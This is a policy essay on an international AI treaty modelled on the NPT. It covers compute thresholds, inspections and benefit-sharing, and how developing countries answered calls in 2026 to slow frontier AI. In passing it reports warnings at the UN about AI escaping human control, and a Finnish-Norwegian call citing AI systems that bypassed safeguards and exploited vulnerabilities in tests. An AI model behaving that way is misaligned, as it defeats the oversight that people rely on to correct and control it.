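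*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) defends the NPT and the chemical weapons treaty as the best precedents for binding limits with inspections. Belfield answers the point about software by distinguishing a finished model from the process of training it. By 2030, a frontier training run might need tens of millions of chips and 5 gigawatts of power, which would be hard to hide. Many steps in making those chips depend on one to three companies, while the dual-use goods on the nuclear suppliers' list each have 6 to 59 manufacturers. Because AI has many uses, O'Keefe would exclude any model without dangerous capabilities from the agreement.

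These answers are good for the largest training runs but less convincing for smaller ones. Belfield concedes that the case would weaken if better algorithms greatly reduced the compute developers need.

### The treaty, article by article

Most of the NPT's main provisions have a counterpart for AI, but each counterpart faces a difficulty that the treaty's drafters did not face, or faced in a milder form.

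| NPT provision | Closest counterpart for AI | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Article I: no transfer of weapons | No sale or release of dangerous model weights | Nobody can recall weights that are already public |
| Article II: no acquisition | No training above an agreed limit | The right limit changes as algorithms improve |
| Article III: inspection of non-nuclear-weapon states | Inspection of large data centres everywhere | Inspectors may see commercial and military secrets |
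| Article IV: peaceful technology | Access to models, chips, training or money | One model can have both peaceful and harmful uses |
| Article VI: talks on disarmament | Restraint by the frontier states | Governments have not agreed what disarmament would mean |
| Article IX.3: special status for early testers | Continued use of models trained before the agreement | Early developers keep an advantage |
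| Article X: withdrawal on three months' notice | Withdrawal, with limits on the use of supplied chips | A state could leave with the chips and start training |

A no-transfer rule for AI would take more away from developing countries than the nuclear rule did in 1968. No nuclear power was making its weapons publicly available, so Article I took nothing away from Kenya or Peru. Developers in both countries can now download Chinese models that are only a few months behind the best public ones. If a treaty stopped companies from releasing the weights of stronger models, these developers would lose a future supply of free technology. Their countries could reasonably expect something in return, even if the rule also protected them from criminals using the same models.

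A treaty could have the effect of a cut-off date without specifying one. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025. Their draft would let owners keep using these models but allow only limited further training. A company in Lagos could use the open-weight models but could not train a rival to the closed ones, which American and Chinese companies would still control. Drafters could reduce this advantage by requiring the owners of closed models to offer supervised access on fixed terms.

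The draft treats countries more equally than the NPT in one respect, since American and Chinese data centres would also face inspection. But a surprise inspection would need the consent of every council member, so if India suspected a secret project in Nevada, the United States could block the visit. Inspections are harder to block under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues cite as their model, because they go ahead unless three-quarters of the members of a 41-country council vote to stop them.

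A country could also join the treaty, import chips for its hospitals and universities, and then withdraw and use them to train a banned model. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict chipmaking equipment more tightly than chips, which wear out or become outdated within a few years. This makes sense for safety, but it also means that developing countries could buy AI hardware and would struggle to learn how to make it, much as nuclear suppliers sell reactors more readily than enrichment plants.

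### What would count as disarmament?

A nuclear power disarms by dismantling warheads while inspectors watch. Deleting an AI model is much weaker evidence of disarmament, because its owner may have kept a copy, and thousands of other people have copies if the model is open-weight. A treaty would therefore have to restrain the frontier states through rules on what they build next, who controls it, or who may inspect it.

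The closest equivalent to disarmament would be for the leading AI states to cap their own training. Scher and colleagues propose a cap below the compute used to train some models that already existed in 2025, which would stop most frontier training immediately. They cite as a precedent the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, under which the United States and other naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships. The NPT is weaker, since Article VI requires only negotiations. But under a fixed compute cap, each new generation of models could still be more capable than the last, much as a limit on the number of warheads would still allow each one to become more powerful.

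Shared control would go further, since an international body would decide what anyone could train. Belfield proposes a joint frontier AI project between the United States and its allies, which might reduce the number of competing developers. But for most developing countries, that would concentrate power in fewer hands. They would have more reason to call it disarmament if countries without frontier AI could vote on what the project built and who could use it.

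Outside inspection of AI companies is the least demanding of these options and could probably begin soonest. A later essay advertised by AI Frontiers argues that the United States and China could make a slowdown verifiable by giving auditors comprehensive access to their major AI companies, without futuristic technology. Inspection does not make a model less capable, so on its own it resembles safeguards more than disarmament. But it would reverse an inequality in the NPT, which requires no inspections in the nuclear-weapon states. Developing countries would gain more if their own experts were on the inspection teams. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the inspectors who approve large training runs would represent only the United States and China.

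### A limit that keeps losing its meaning

The IAEA's 8-kilogram measure for plutonium hardly changes over time, but a compute limit weakens as developers find ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations:

operations needed after *t* years = operations needed today ÷ (yearly efficiency gain)ᵗ

Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 4.6 × 10²³ (10²⁶ ÷ 6³) after three years, which is below the threshold of Scher and colleagues' ban. Their draft relies on an older estimate of a threefold yearly gain, under which the same model would still take about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations and remain banned.

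The difference also affects what people could do in secret. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100 chips, the largest cluster their draft would leave undeclared, would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. The same chips could perform 4.6 × 10²³ in about eleven months. After three years of sixfold gains, a small group with $500,000 of hardware might be able to train a model that only a large data centre can train in a reasonable time today. The run would still be illegal without approval, but inspectors would have trouble finding it.

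Higher limits become outdated in the same way. Belfield describes 10²⁶ operations as an emerging standard for extra scrutiny. If training efficiency improved sixfold each year, a developer could match a model trained at that level with about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations a year later. A treaty that applied only above 10²⁶ would not cover the new model.

Proposals for AI treaties differ widely on where to set the limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, only four of which set compute thresholds. Those four would ban training above levels ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a thousandfold difference that sixfold yearly gains would cover in less than four years. Belfield expects the threshold to rise over time so that it covers only the few largest models. A government that wants to keep a particular danger out of reach would instead have to lower it. Negotiators would need to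 choose between these policies before they argued about a number.

Scher and colleagues also want to restrict research that makes training more efficient, because it would weaken their limit. This restriction would fall heavily on countries with few chips, since efficiency is how their developers can compete with richer rivals. A researcher in Bangalore who found a way to train a Hindi model at a tenth of the cost might be violating the treaty. The draft exempts research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, if it does not advance general abilities. Language models would be a difficult case, because a method that improves a Hindi model would often improve any other.

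Compute limits also miss some of the danger. Scher and Thiergart (2025) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that much of it may come from further training of existing models, or from running them. Compute would therefore work better for deciding which models to inspect than for deciding which are dangerous. A large training run could trigger tests, and the results could determine what the developer may do with the model. But nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so some dangerous models would exist before the tests revealed them. Smaller developers would also face new costs if governments set the threshold for testing low enough to be useful.

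Even a pause that both leading powers want might not last long. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement between two rivals, each of which could secretly resume development. As compute grows, a cheater can reach the frozen frontier sooner, leaving the other side less time to respond. In one example, the rivals can sustain cooperation for 18.9 months. Verified safety research that both sides match extends this to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8. These figures depend on the example's assumptions, but they suggest that reviews every five years, as under the NPT, would be too infrequent. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* (McNamara, 2024) notes that governments took about 25 years after nuclear weapons arrived to negotiate a global non-proliferation framework and put it into effect.

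### Can access spread the danger?

A nuclear supplier can share reactor fuel, which is far from weapons material, without sharing the dangerous plants that enrich it. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent, weapons usually need about 90 per cent, and inspectors can measure the difference. The benefits of a general AI model can't be separated from its dangers in this way, because the knowledge of biology or software that makes it useful may also make it dangerous. Google DeepMind (2023) recognised this tension between sharing the benefits of AI and preventing dangerous systems from spreading.

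How much danger spreads depends on the kind of access the supplier gives. Under supervised access, users send requests over the internet to a model that stays on the supplier's computers, while a transfer of weights gives recipients the model itself, which they can then change.

| Form of access | What the recipient gains | What the supplier can still control | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised use over the internet | Use of a very capable model | Can block harmful requests and end the service | The recipient depends on the supplier, which may see sensitive data |
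| A model on locked hardware in the recipient's country | A local service and better control of data | Can disable the model, if the hardware resists tampering | Someone may steal the weights |
| A specialised model, such as one that reads X-rays | Independent use for one task | Very little | The model cannot do other work |
| Transfer of a general model's weights | Lasting control and freedom to adapt the model | Almost nothing | Users can copy the model and remove its protections |

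O'Keefe worries most that a country could accept chips and weights under a benefit-sharing agreement, then leave the agreement and keep them. For the most dangerous models, supervised access is safer, but it gives the supplier power over the recipient. If a health ministry used an American model to schedule operations and check prescriptions, a dispute over trade or sanctions could interrupt its hospitals' work.

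India had a similar experience with nuclear fuel. In 1963 the United States agreed to supply the Tarapur power station for thirty years, but it stopped after Congress passed a stricter export law in 1978. France took over in 1982. As a partial remedy for such cases, the IAEA later created a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for member states that cannot buy fuel on the open market.

An AI treaty could create a comparable reserve. An international agency could run several capable models in data centres in different countries and serve any member that kept the safety rules but lost its normal supplier. Companies would have to license their models to the agency, which would need stringent security to prevent theft of the weights. The agency would also have to update the models often, because AI models lose their usefulness much faster than stored uranium does. Specialised models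 would be easier to share permanently, and they might be enough for many clinics and farms.

### Why would frontier states sign and keep their word?

Frontier states have reasons of their own to want limits on AI. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to agree only if both become convinced that superintelligence threatens them too, and they admit that the political will does not yet exist. Belfield adds that countries with strict rules would not want to lose business to a "compute haven" with lax ones. In Hatz's summary, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the NPT became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both gained from stopping the further spread of nuclear weapons.

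None of this explains why frontier states would share benefits with countries that could not build dangerous AI anyway. Belfield's agreement needs only a small group of chip-producing states to participate actively. *Sharing the AI Windfall* argues that the American government might offer money or monitored access to advanced models to secure international agreements, and O'Keefe thinks such offers would have to compete with technological aid from China. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, also see rivalry between the two countries as a major influence on how AI's gains spread.

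Developing countries have very unequal leverage in negotiating such a treaty. Malaysia has data centres that a foreign company could use to avoid the rules, so other states need its consent, but few would fear a secret training run in Malawi. If each negotiated alone, Malaysia would probably get chips and investment, while Malawi would get much less, such as a training course. Developing countries could do better by negotiating together, with those that have data centres refusing to consent unless those without them also benefit. Their leverage may also grow as training AI becomes cheaper, because more of them will be able to host a dangerous run.

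A promise of support would be harder to enforce than to obtain. Developing countries' climate commitments depend on receiving support, but AI safety duties could not safely work that way, because a country that had not received its money should not gain the right to train a dangerous model. Yet unconditional duties, like those in the NPT, would give recipients little leverage over frontier states that did not pay. An AI treaty would therefore need penalties that hurt those states without making anyone less safe.

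Members could, for example, agree in advance to cover missed payments with a charge on AI companies' sales. Suppose frontier states owed a fund $3 billion a year and paid only $2 billion. If their companies sold $50 billion of AI services in other members' markets, a temporary charge of 2 per cent would raise the missing $1 billion. The United States has threatened tariffs against countries that tax digital services, so it would probably resist such a clause. Without the clause, recipients would again depend on donors' goodwill.

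Existing models for funding and technology transfer are weaker than this. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends AI development funds run through the UN, the World Bank and regional banks, and controlled sharing of compute, algorithms and data. Its precedents include the Global Environment Facility, whose latest funding round was more than a quarter smaller than the previous one. They also include the technology-transfer provisions of the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, which require rich countries to give their companies incentives to transfer technology to the poorest countries. The poorest countries have long complained about the results.

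Developing countries could also ask for payment before they accept the limits. Frontier states could put several years of contributions into a fund, and companies could sign access contracts with the agency, before the other members' duties took effect. This would delay the agreement, a serious drawback if the danger is close, so members might accept the most urgent limits at once and the rest once the money arrived. A future American president could still withdraw from the treaty, but could not easily take back money already in the fund.

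## How did developing countries answer the 2026 calls to slow frontier AI?

Developing countries gave no common answer to the calls to slow frontier AI. At the United Nations in September 2026, Pakistan accepted the case for pacing, provided a few states did not control it, while Nigeria attributed much of the fear of AI to paranoia and distrust. Most other developing countries whose remarks drew press attention asked for a role in writing the rules or access to the technology, and took no clear position on how fast frontier development should go. They seldom mentioned the climate treaties or the NPT, though several repeated complaints that diplomats have long made about these treaties.

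### From New Delhi to the Security Council

Access to AI was the main theme early in the year. From 16 to 20 February, India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the first summit in its series to be held in the Global South. The series had begun in Britain in 2023 with a meeting on safety. In New Delhi, "secure and trusted AI" was one of seven themes, along with science, skills and wider access to AI resources. By March, 92 countries had signed the summit's declaration, according to a May policy brief from the South Centre. AI companies also voluntarily committed to improve understanding of how people use AI and to test models better across languages and cultures, but neither commitment would slow them down.

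The pressure to slow down came from inside the industry. On 28 July, in the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the call (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). The United States could arrange much of this with its own companies, without the consent of the governments of users in Lagos and Dhaka, who would also be affected.

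Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman took their case to the UN Security Council on 23 September. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio warned the Council about AI that escapes human control. *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (The News International, 2026) reports that the United States rejected any move towards international controls. President Trump had dismissed concerns about AI risk as a "hoax".

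Developing countries were therefore responding to a proposal the American government had already rejected. No one was offering them American restraint in exchange for their own, as an NPT-style bargain would require. The September speeches show what these governments want more clearly than what they would give up to get it.

China's position could appeal to many developing countries. Its representative, Fu Cong, warned against "digital hegemony", described AI as "a shared asset for all humanity" and called for more open-source cooperation. Developers in poorer countries already build on Chinese open-weight models, so China was promising more of something they use. But open-weight models can't be recalled once released, so releasing them conflicts with slowing frontier AI. China also wanted technology companies to accept public regulation and oversight, which would be easier to combine with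 a slowdown.

### Pacing or gatekeeping?

Pakistan responded to the proposal most directly. Its foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, agreed that competition was driving a race that no one could win safely, according to The Express Tribune's *Pakistan warns against AI-driven inequality* (2026). Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026) adds that he wanted humans to keep control over the design of AI systems and limit how quickly their abilities grow. This is close to what the company employees had asked for in July.

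Dar then set a condition, telling the Council that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping." If a few countries or companies set the pace while restrictions held everyone else back, he said, existing divides would grow and a safety agenda could become a means of exclusion.

Whether a limit amounts to gatekeeping depends partly on whom it stops and when. A cap on the compute used in a single training run stops a country once its largest run reaches the cap:

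years until the cap binds = log(cap ÷ largest run today) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

If Indian developers start from Waslekar's figure of 10²³ operations and quadruple the size of their largest training run every year, they would reach a cap of 10²⁶ operations in about five years and a cap of 10²⁴ in about twenty months. Until they reached it, the higher cap would restrict only developers much closer to the frontier. The lower cap would soon stop both leaders and followers, but the leaders would keep the stronger models they had already trained. Restrictions on chip exports could slow Indian developers without slowing those in California.

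Dar's objection is therefore strongest against export restrictions, weaker against a low cap and weakest against a high one. The safety argument may instead favor a low cap, since it would prevent more of the dangerous training. Pakistan could reasonably accept a low cap if it came with access to existing models.

The restrictions Dar feared were not hypothetical. The American chip rule of November again required licences for Pakistan, though pacing was not its purpose.

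Dar also used the language of nuclear diplomacy, asking for confidence-building measures to reduce mistrust and prevent accidental escalation. He did not want AI to become part of the arms race. Such measures come more from arms control between rivals than from the NPT. Under a 1988 agreement, for example, India and Pakistan exchange lists of their nuclear installations every January. An AI version might require governments to announce large training runs in advance. This would avoid creating a privileged class of states but would not stop a dangerous run.

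Dar wanted governments to address AI under the UN, with every country taking part, which would answer the complaint about gatekeeping. But universal talks are slow, and he had just agreed that the race was unsafe. If the United States and China ever agreed on an urgent limit, Pakistan would have to choose between accepting their rules and waiting for rules that every country had discussed.

Nigeria took a very different view. Speaking for President Bola Tinubu on 24 September, Vice President Kashim Shettima told the UN General Assembly, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia" (Premium Times, *Nigeria's Address At 81st United Nations General Assembly (Full Text)*, 2026). He compared AI to a knife, which can kill in an attacker's hands and save a life in a surgeon's, and attributed much of the anxiety about AI to distrust between people and nations.

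The comparison to a knife fits the danger of misuse, since a criminal and a hospital can both use the same model. It does not address Bengio's warning about systems that act outside human control, because a knife has no aims of its own. A government that thinks of AI only as a tool will probably want laws about its use and see little reason to slow its development.

Nigeria's speech also shows that a government can support the climate principle without extending it to AI. Just before the passage on AI, Nigeria calls for an energy transition that reflects "historical responsibility and capacity". It also calls for climate finance based on "equity and shared responsibility rather than charity", and notes that Africa produces less than 4 per cent of greenhouse gas emissions. On AI, it describes its investments in broadband and research and invites other countries to work with its young people.

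The difference probably arises because Nigeria accepts the danger from climate change but considers much of the fear of AI exaggerated. The climate principle divides the work of dealing with a danger that everyone accepts, so Nigeria has more reason to ask who should pay to reduce climate change than who should pay to make AI safe. It could still use the principle to make a separate claim to a share of AI's benefits.

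### Rules, minerals and models

Other governments worried more about who would write the rules. Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, told the Security Council that developing countries should not simply receive standards they had too little part in creating. They "cannot be reduced to the role of mere users", she said, according to a Reuters report carried by Dunya News, *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026). In the General Assembly, the country's prime minister, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, supported a proposed fund for AI capacity-building and linked AI infrastructure to minerals such as cobalt.

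South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, also linked Africa's minerals to its right to help make the rules, and wanted more of them processed on the continent. DR Congo has some bargaining power because it mines roughly three-quarters of the world's cobalt. But most cobalt goes into batteries, so an export ban would hurt carmakers more than AI companies. Minerals may help these countries win factories and better prices, but give them much less influence over the speed of AI development.

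Barbados wanted every state to have a chance to shape the rules. IANS's *India backs sovereign AI models at UN* (2026) reports that Belize's prime minister, John Briceño, warned that badly governed AI could expose critical systems, put people out of work and make developing countries dependent on technology and rules from elsewhere. He added that national laws could not control a technology that crosses every border. Belize therefore needs international rules for protection, even though other countries might impose them on it.

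Türkiye asked for the most formal arrangement, a UN convention on AI. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan said a common legal framework was "long overdue". A convention would have to classify countries like Türkiye, which belongs to the OECD and in 1992 was on both of the climate convention's lists of countries with extra duties. Türkiye spent years trying to get off those lists, and in 2001 the other parties agreed to remove it from the list of countries that must provide finance. An AI treaty with fixed lists could start the same argument again.

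Some demands were closer to what the climate treaties promise. Prime Minister Tarique Rahman of Bangladesh asked for technology transfer, training and affordable access, so that the digital divide would not become an AI divide. Malaysia's foreign minister, Mohamad Haji Hasan, said the Global South could not just be "a destination for data centres" while others made the decisions. He also objected to developing countries bearing the demands on water, energy and land while most of the profit went elsewhere. His objection is close to an argument from contribution, in which those who profit from AI would pay for the damage their facilities do.

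India put national freedom first, with its foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defending "the right of each nation" to build its own models and decide how to use them according to its own priorities. webindia123's *EAM Jaishankar highlights AI role in human empowerment at UNGA* (2026) quotes other parts of the speech, in which he described technology as a growing source of anxiety and said that misuse of AI was "sharpening bias". India acknowledged some harms but did not present them as a reason to slow down.

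The right to build models that Jaishankar claimed resembles the right to peaceful nuclear energy in Article IV of the NPT, but the Article IV right is conditional, and he attached no safety promise to his. The omission hardly matters while Indian models are far from the frontier. If India reached the frontier, other countries would want to know whether the right covered a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. India earlier objected to the NPT because its duties were unequal, so India could accept a safety condition that applied to every country without contradicting itself.

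Argentina opposed restrictions on principle. President Javier Milei argued that government control of AI innovation would give some people power over what everyone else could create. He promised tax incentives and limited liability for companies that operate with AI agents. Limited liability conflicts with the view of Barbados's prime minister that AI companies should pay for hacking by their agents. If an agent from a company in Buenos Aires hacked a Barbadian bank, an Argentine law limiting the company's liability could leave the bank with part of the loss.

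### The speeches compared

The table covers nine governments from Jahangir and Hendrix's review of the UN debates, plus Malaysia and Belize from the IANS report. It omits Japan and South Korea, which were also in the review, because they are wealthy. "Severe risk" means large-scale danger from AI itself, as distinct from bias or inequality. A demand for money or technology, or a complaint about the environmental costs of data centres, counts as an echo of the climate treaties. A warning about an arms race or exclusion from AI, or a claim to a national right to AI, counts as an echo of nuclear diplomacy. Demands for a say in the rules fit both categories, so they count towards neither.

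| Country | Accepts severe risk? | Supports restraint? | Main demand | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | Yes | Yes, with conditions | Decisions at the UN, without exclusion | Nuclear, echoed |
| Nigeria | Accepts possible military use, but sees paranoia | No | Investment and cooperation | Climate principle named, but only for climate |
| India | Mentions misuse and bias | No clear position | Right to build its own models | Nuclear, echoed |
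| DR Congo | No clear position | No clear position | A part in making standards, and a fund | Climate, echoed |
| South Africa | No clear position | No clear position | African role in the rules, more mineral processing | Neither |
| Barbados | Says AI will affect every state | No clear position | Rules that every state can shape | Neither |
| Belize | Partly: threats to critical systems | Supports rules beyond national law | Protection from harm and dependence | Neither |
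| Bangladesh | No clear position | No clear position | Technology transfer, skills and access | Climate, echoed |
| Malaysia | Says the risks are enormous | No clear position | Partnership, and fair sharing of data-centre costs | Climate, echoed |
| Türkiye | No clear position | Supports a legal framework | A UN convention | Neither |
| Argentina | No; fears government control more | No | No preemptive regulation | Neither |

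These classifications are based on published remarks about AI, most of them short quotations that journalists chose. A government listed under "no clear position" may still have one, and a speaker may have mentioned a treaty elsewhere in the speech. The president of the Assembly, Khalilur Rahman of Bangladesh, said that 128 delegations had raised AI, whereas only five had done so four years earlier. The eleven governments here are too few to show how common each view was among the rest, and their remarks do not show how any of them would vote on an actual limit.

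The table suggests that a speaker's view of the danger matters more than the precedent they have in mind. Pakistan and India both echo nuclear disputes, but only Pakistan clearly supported restraint. Neither Bangladesh nor Malaysia, which both echo the climate treaties, asked frontier developers to slow down.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres explicitly likened the debate over AI to the one over climate change and said that developing countries should have an equal voice in both. In July he had told an AI conference in Shanghai that "every nation needs a seat at the table", Global Issues reported. His comparison concerned equal participation, which is less controversial than unequal duties. Developing countries already have an equal formal voice in climate talks, where governments decide by consensus, but they still received the $100 billion two years late.

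### Four invitations

In the last months of 2026, governments offered developing countries several ways to take part in managing advanced AI. Finland and Norway made the first offer on 21 September. In President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), leaders warned that capable AI systems had recently bypassed safeguards in tests and exploited vulnerabilities. They asked for testing before release, independent evaluation and common standards, and wanted governments to explore creating an international institution. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), they also wanted shared incident reporting, and the institution might have UN backing.

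The call began with 22 leaders from 20 countries, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). The president's office said the leaders came from around the world, though the first countries it listed after the two sponsors were Denmark, Iceland, Estonia, Latvia and the Netherlands. A day later, Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) gave the count as 21 countries and the European Commission.

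The call's aims should suit several developing countries. Belize wants protection that national law cannot provide, Türkiye wants a common legal framework, and Pakistan wants international guardrails. But two rich northern European countries launched the call, and governments that joined later had less chance to influence the text. As it circulated, Jaishankar asked for greater inclusion of the Global South, according to Outlook India's *‘Need Greater Inclusion’* (2026). The call's sponsors could answer that objection by letting developing countries help design the proposed institution and serve on its testing teams.

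China has a rival offer, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Dar told the Security Council that Pakistan was joining as a founding member and called the organisation a concrete step towards developing AI "for good, and for all". Founding members can normally help write an organisation's rules, as many speakers had asked to do. But Dar also warned against fragmentation in AI governance, which a separate organisation initiated by China could worsen if the United States and its allies stayed out.

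In November, a group of governments published another text, the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026). They reaffirmed a "common responsibility" for building advanced AI that is safe and "widely available to all". The first phrase covers only the first half of the climate principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", and the second expresses a general hope of access. The declaration's value to poorer countries will depend on whether its signatories accept that some of them must do or pay more than others.

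The newest proposal is the Manchester Compact, which the British Prime Minister's Office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek agreement on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. In September he had told the UN General Assembly that he wanted a single set of global principles and standards.

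Developing countries have said little publicly about the compact because Burnham announced it so recently, but their September speeches suggest how they might respond. Pakistan also wants humans to keep control of AI, while Argentina would probably resist any binding checks. India could accept disclosure and oversight more easily than a limit on the models it may train. A single global standard would need careful wording to satisfy a government that wants each nation to set its own priorities.

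Using the G20 as the forum makes agreement harder. Argentina, Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Türkiye are members, but Barbados, Belize, Bangladesh and Pakistan are not, and Nigeria and DR Congo are represented only through the African Union. Several of the governments most interested in international rules would therefore depend on others to speak for them. Britain could take a draft of the compact to the UN's second Global Dialogue on AI Governance in New York in May 2027, before the G20 settles it. This would take longer but give Barbados a chance to shape the text.

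### Why the answers differ

Countries' answers depended partly on what each can do with AI. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, sorts developing countries by capability and by what they want from AI governance. It measures capability in infrastructure, research, capital, skills and regulation, and bases its assessment of each government's priorities on national strategies, draft laws, budgets and partnerships. The table lists the four resulting types alongside the September speeches.

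| Type | Examples in the report | Priority | Speeches in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development-first | Most African Union members | Using AI for development | DR Congo backed a capacity fund; Nigeria rejected "paranoia" |
| Rule-balancing | Members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) | Adopting outside rules on safety and compliance | Singapore wanted safeguards that keep people in control; Malaysia wanted partnership |
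| Sovereignty-shaping | India, Brazil, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia | Independence in technology and regulation | India defended national models; Saudi Arabia promoted its AI centres |
| External-embedding | Pacific and Caribbean island states | Working through regional and global bodies | Barbados wanted rules that every state can shape |

Cai and Guan treat capability as the main cause of these differences, because it determines which choices a government can realistically make. They cite a count of about 260 data centres in all of Africa and more than 4,400 in the United States. A country with almost no compute cannot plan to train a frontier model, so its government asks for training and access. India has engineers, a large market and some computing power, so it has more to lose from a rule that limits new developers.

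The typology predicts what governments ask for better than it predicts how dangerous they think AI is. Nigeria and DR Congo are both in the African Union, but Nigeria tried to calm fears about AI while DR Congo focused on who sets the standards. Capability does not explain Argentina's position well either. Milei's position probably reflects his general opposition to regulation more than the number of data centres in Argentina, and a future president could reverse it without any change in capability.

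The island states often depend on templates from the UN or regional organisations, but they also wanted a larger role. Barbados asked to help write the rules and hosted a meeting of the UN's scientific panel on AI in November. A small government can gain influence by hosting talks and proposing wording, even if its country has no AI company.

Cai and Guan expect the Global South to cooperate loosely on particular subjects rather than become a united "third pole" in AI governance soon. Their examples are affordable compute, open models, data in local languages and AI for public services. These all concern access, the subject on which the September speakers had the most in common. The examples do not include a limit on frontier training, on which Pakistan and Argentina would find little to agree. Cai and Guan also treat China as one of the three powers surrounding the Global South, alongside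 the United States and the European Union, although China calls itself a developing country.

Cai and Guan argue that inclusion depends less on representation than on the ability to evaluate models, regulate purchases, build datasets and use computing power. They published this for the Shanghai conference where Guterres asked for a seat for every nation. The two aims support each other, but governments could provide seats within months, while a capable testing office may take years to build. Negotiators would therefore be wise to start funding testing offices before the talks on limits begin.

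Climate talks have long had a related split between small island states and large emerging economies. The island states began negotiating as a group in 1990, because rising seas threatened them regardless of which countries produced the emissions. At Copenhagen in 2009, Tuvalu proposed a new legal agreement that would also have covered large developing countries, and China and India opposed it. At Glasgow in 2021, India and China succeeded in changing a promise to phase out coal power to "phase down", and island states protested. The large emerging economies saw the climate principle as protection for their growth, while the islands needed every big emitter to act, including those that weren't rich.

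Developing countries show signs of the same division over AI. Barbados and Belize want international rules because they can do little to protect themselves alone, while India, which has a growing industry, puts national freedom first. But the split is milder so far. Sea-level rise threatens low-lying islands first, whereas an AI system that escaped control could harm India as badly as Barbados. The islands also want AI technology, whereas nobody wanted the carbon dioxide from coal plants.

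The most important difference is that India was already a large emitter by the time of the Copenhagen climate talks, but it is not yet a frontier AI developer. Barbados therefore has little reason today to ask India to stop training models. If Indian or Gulf companies reach the frontier, Barbados may want limits on them for the same reason that Tuvalu wanted limits on Chinese and Indian emissions.
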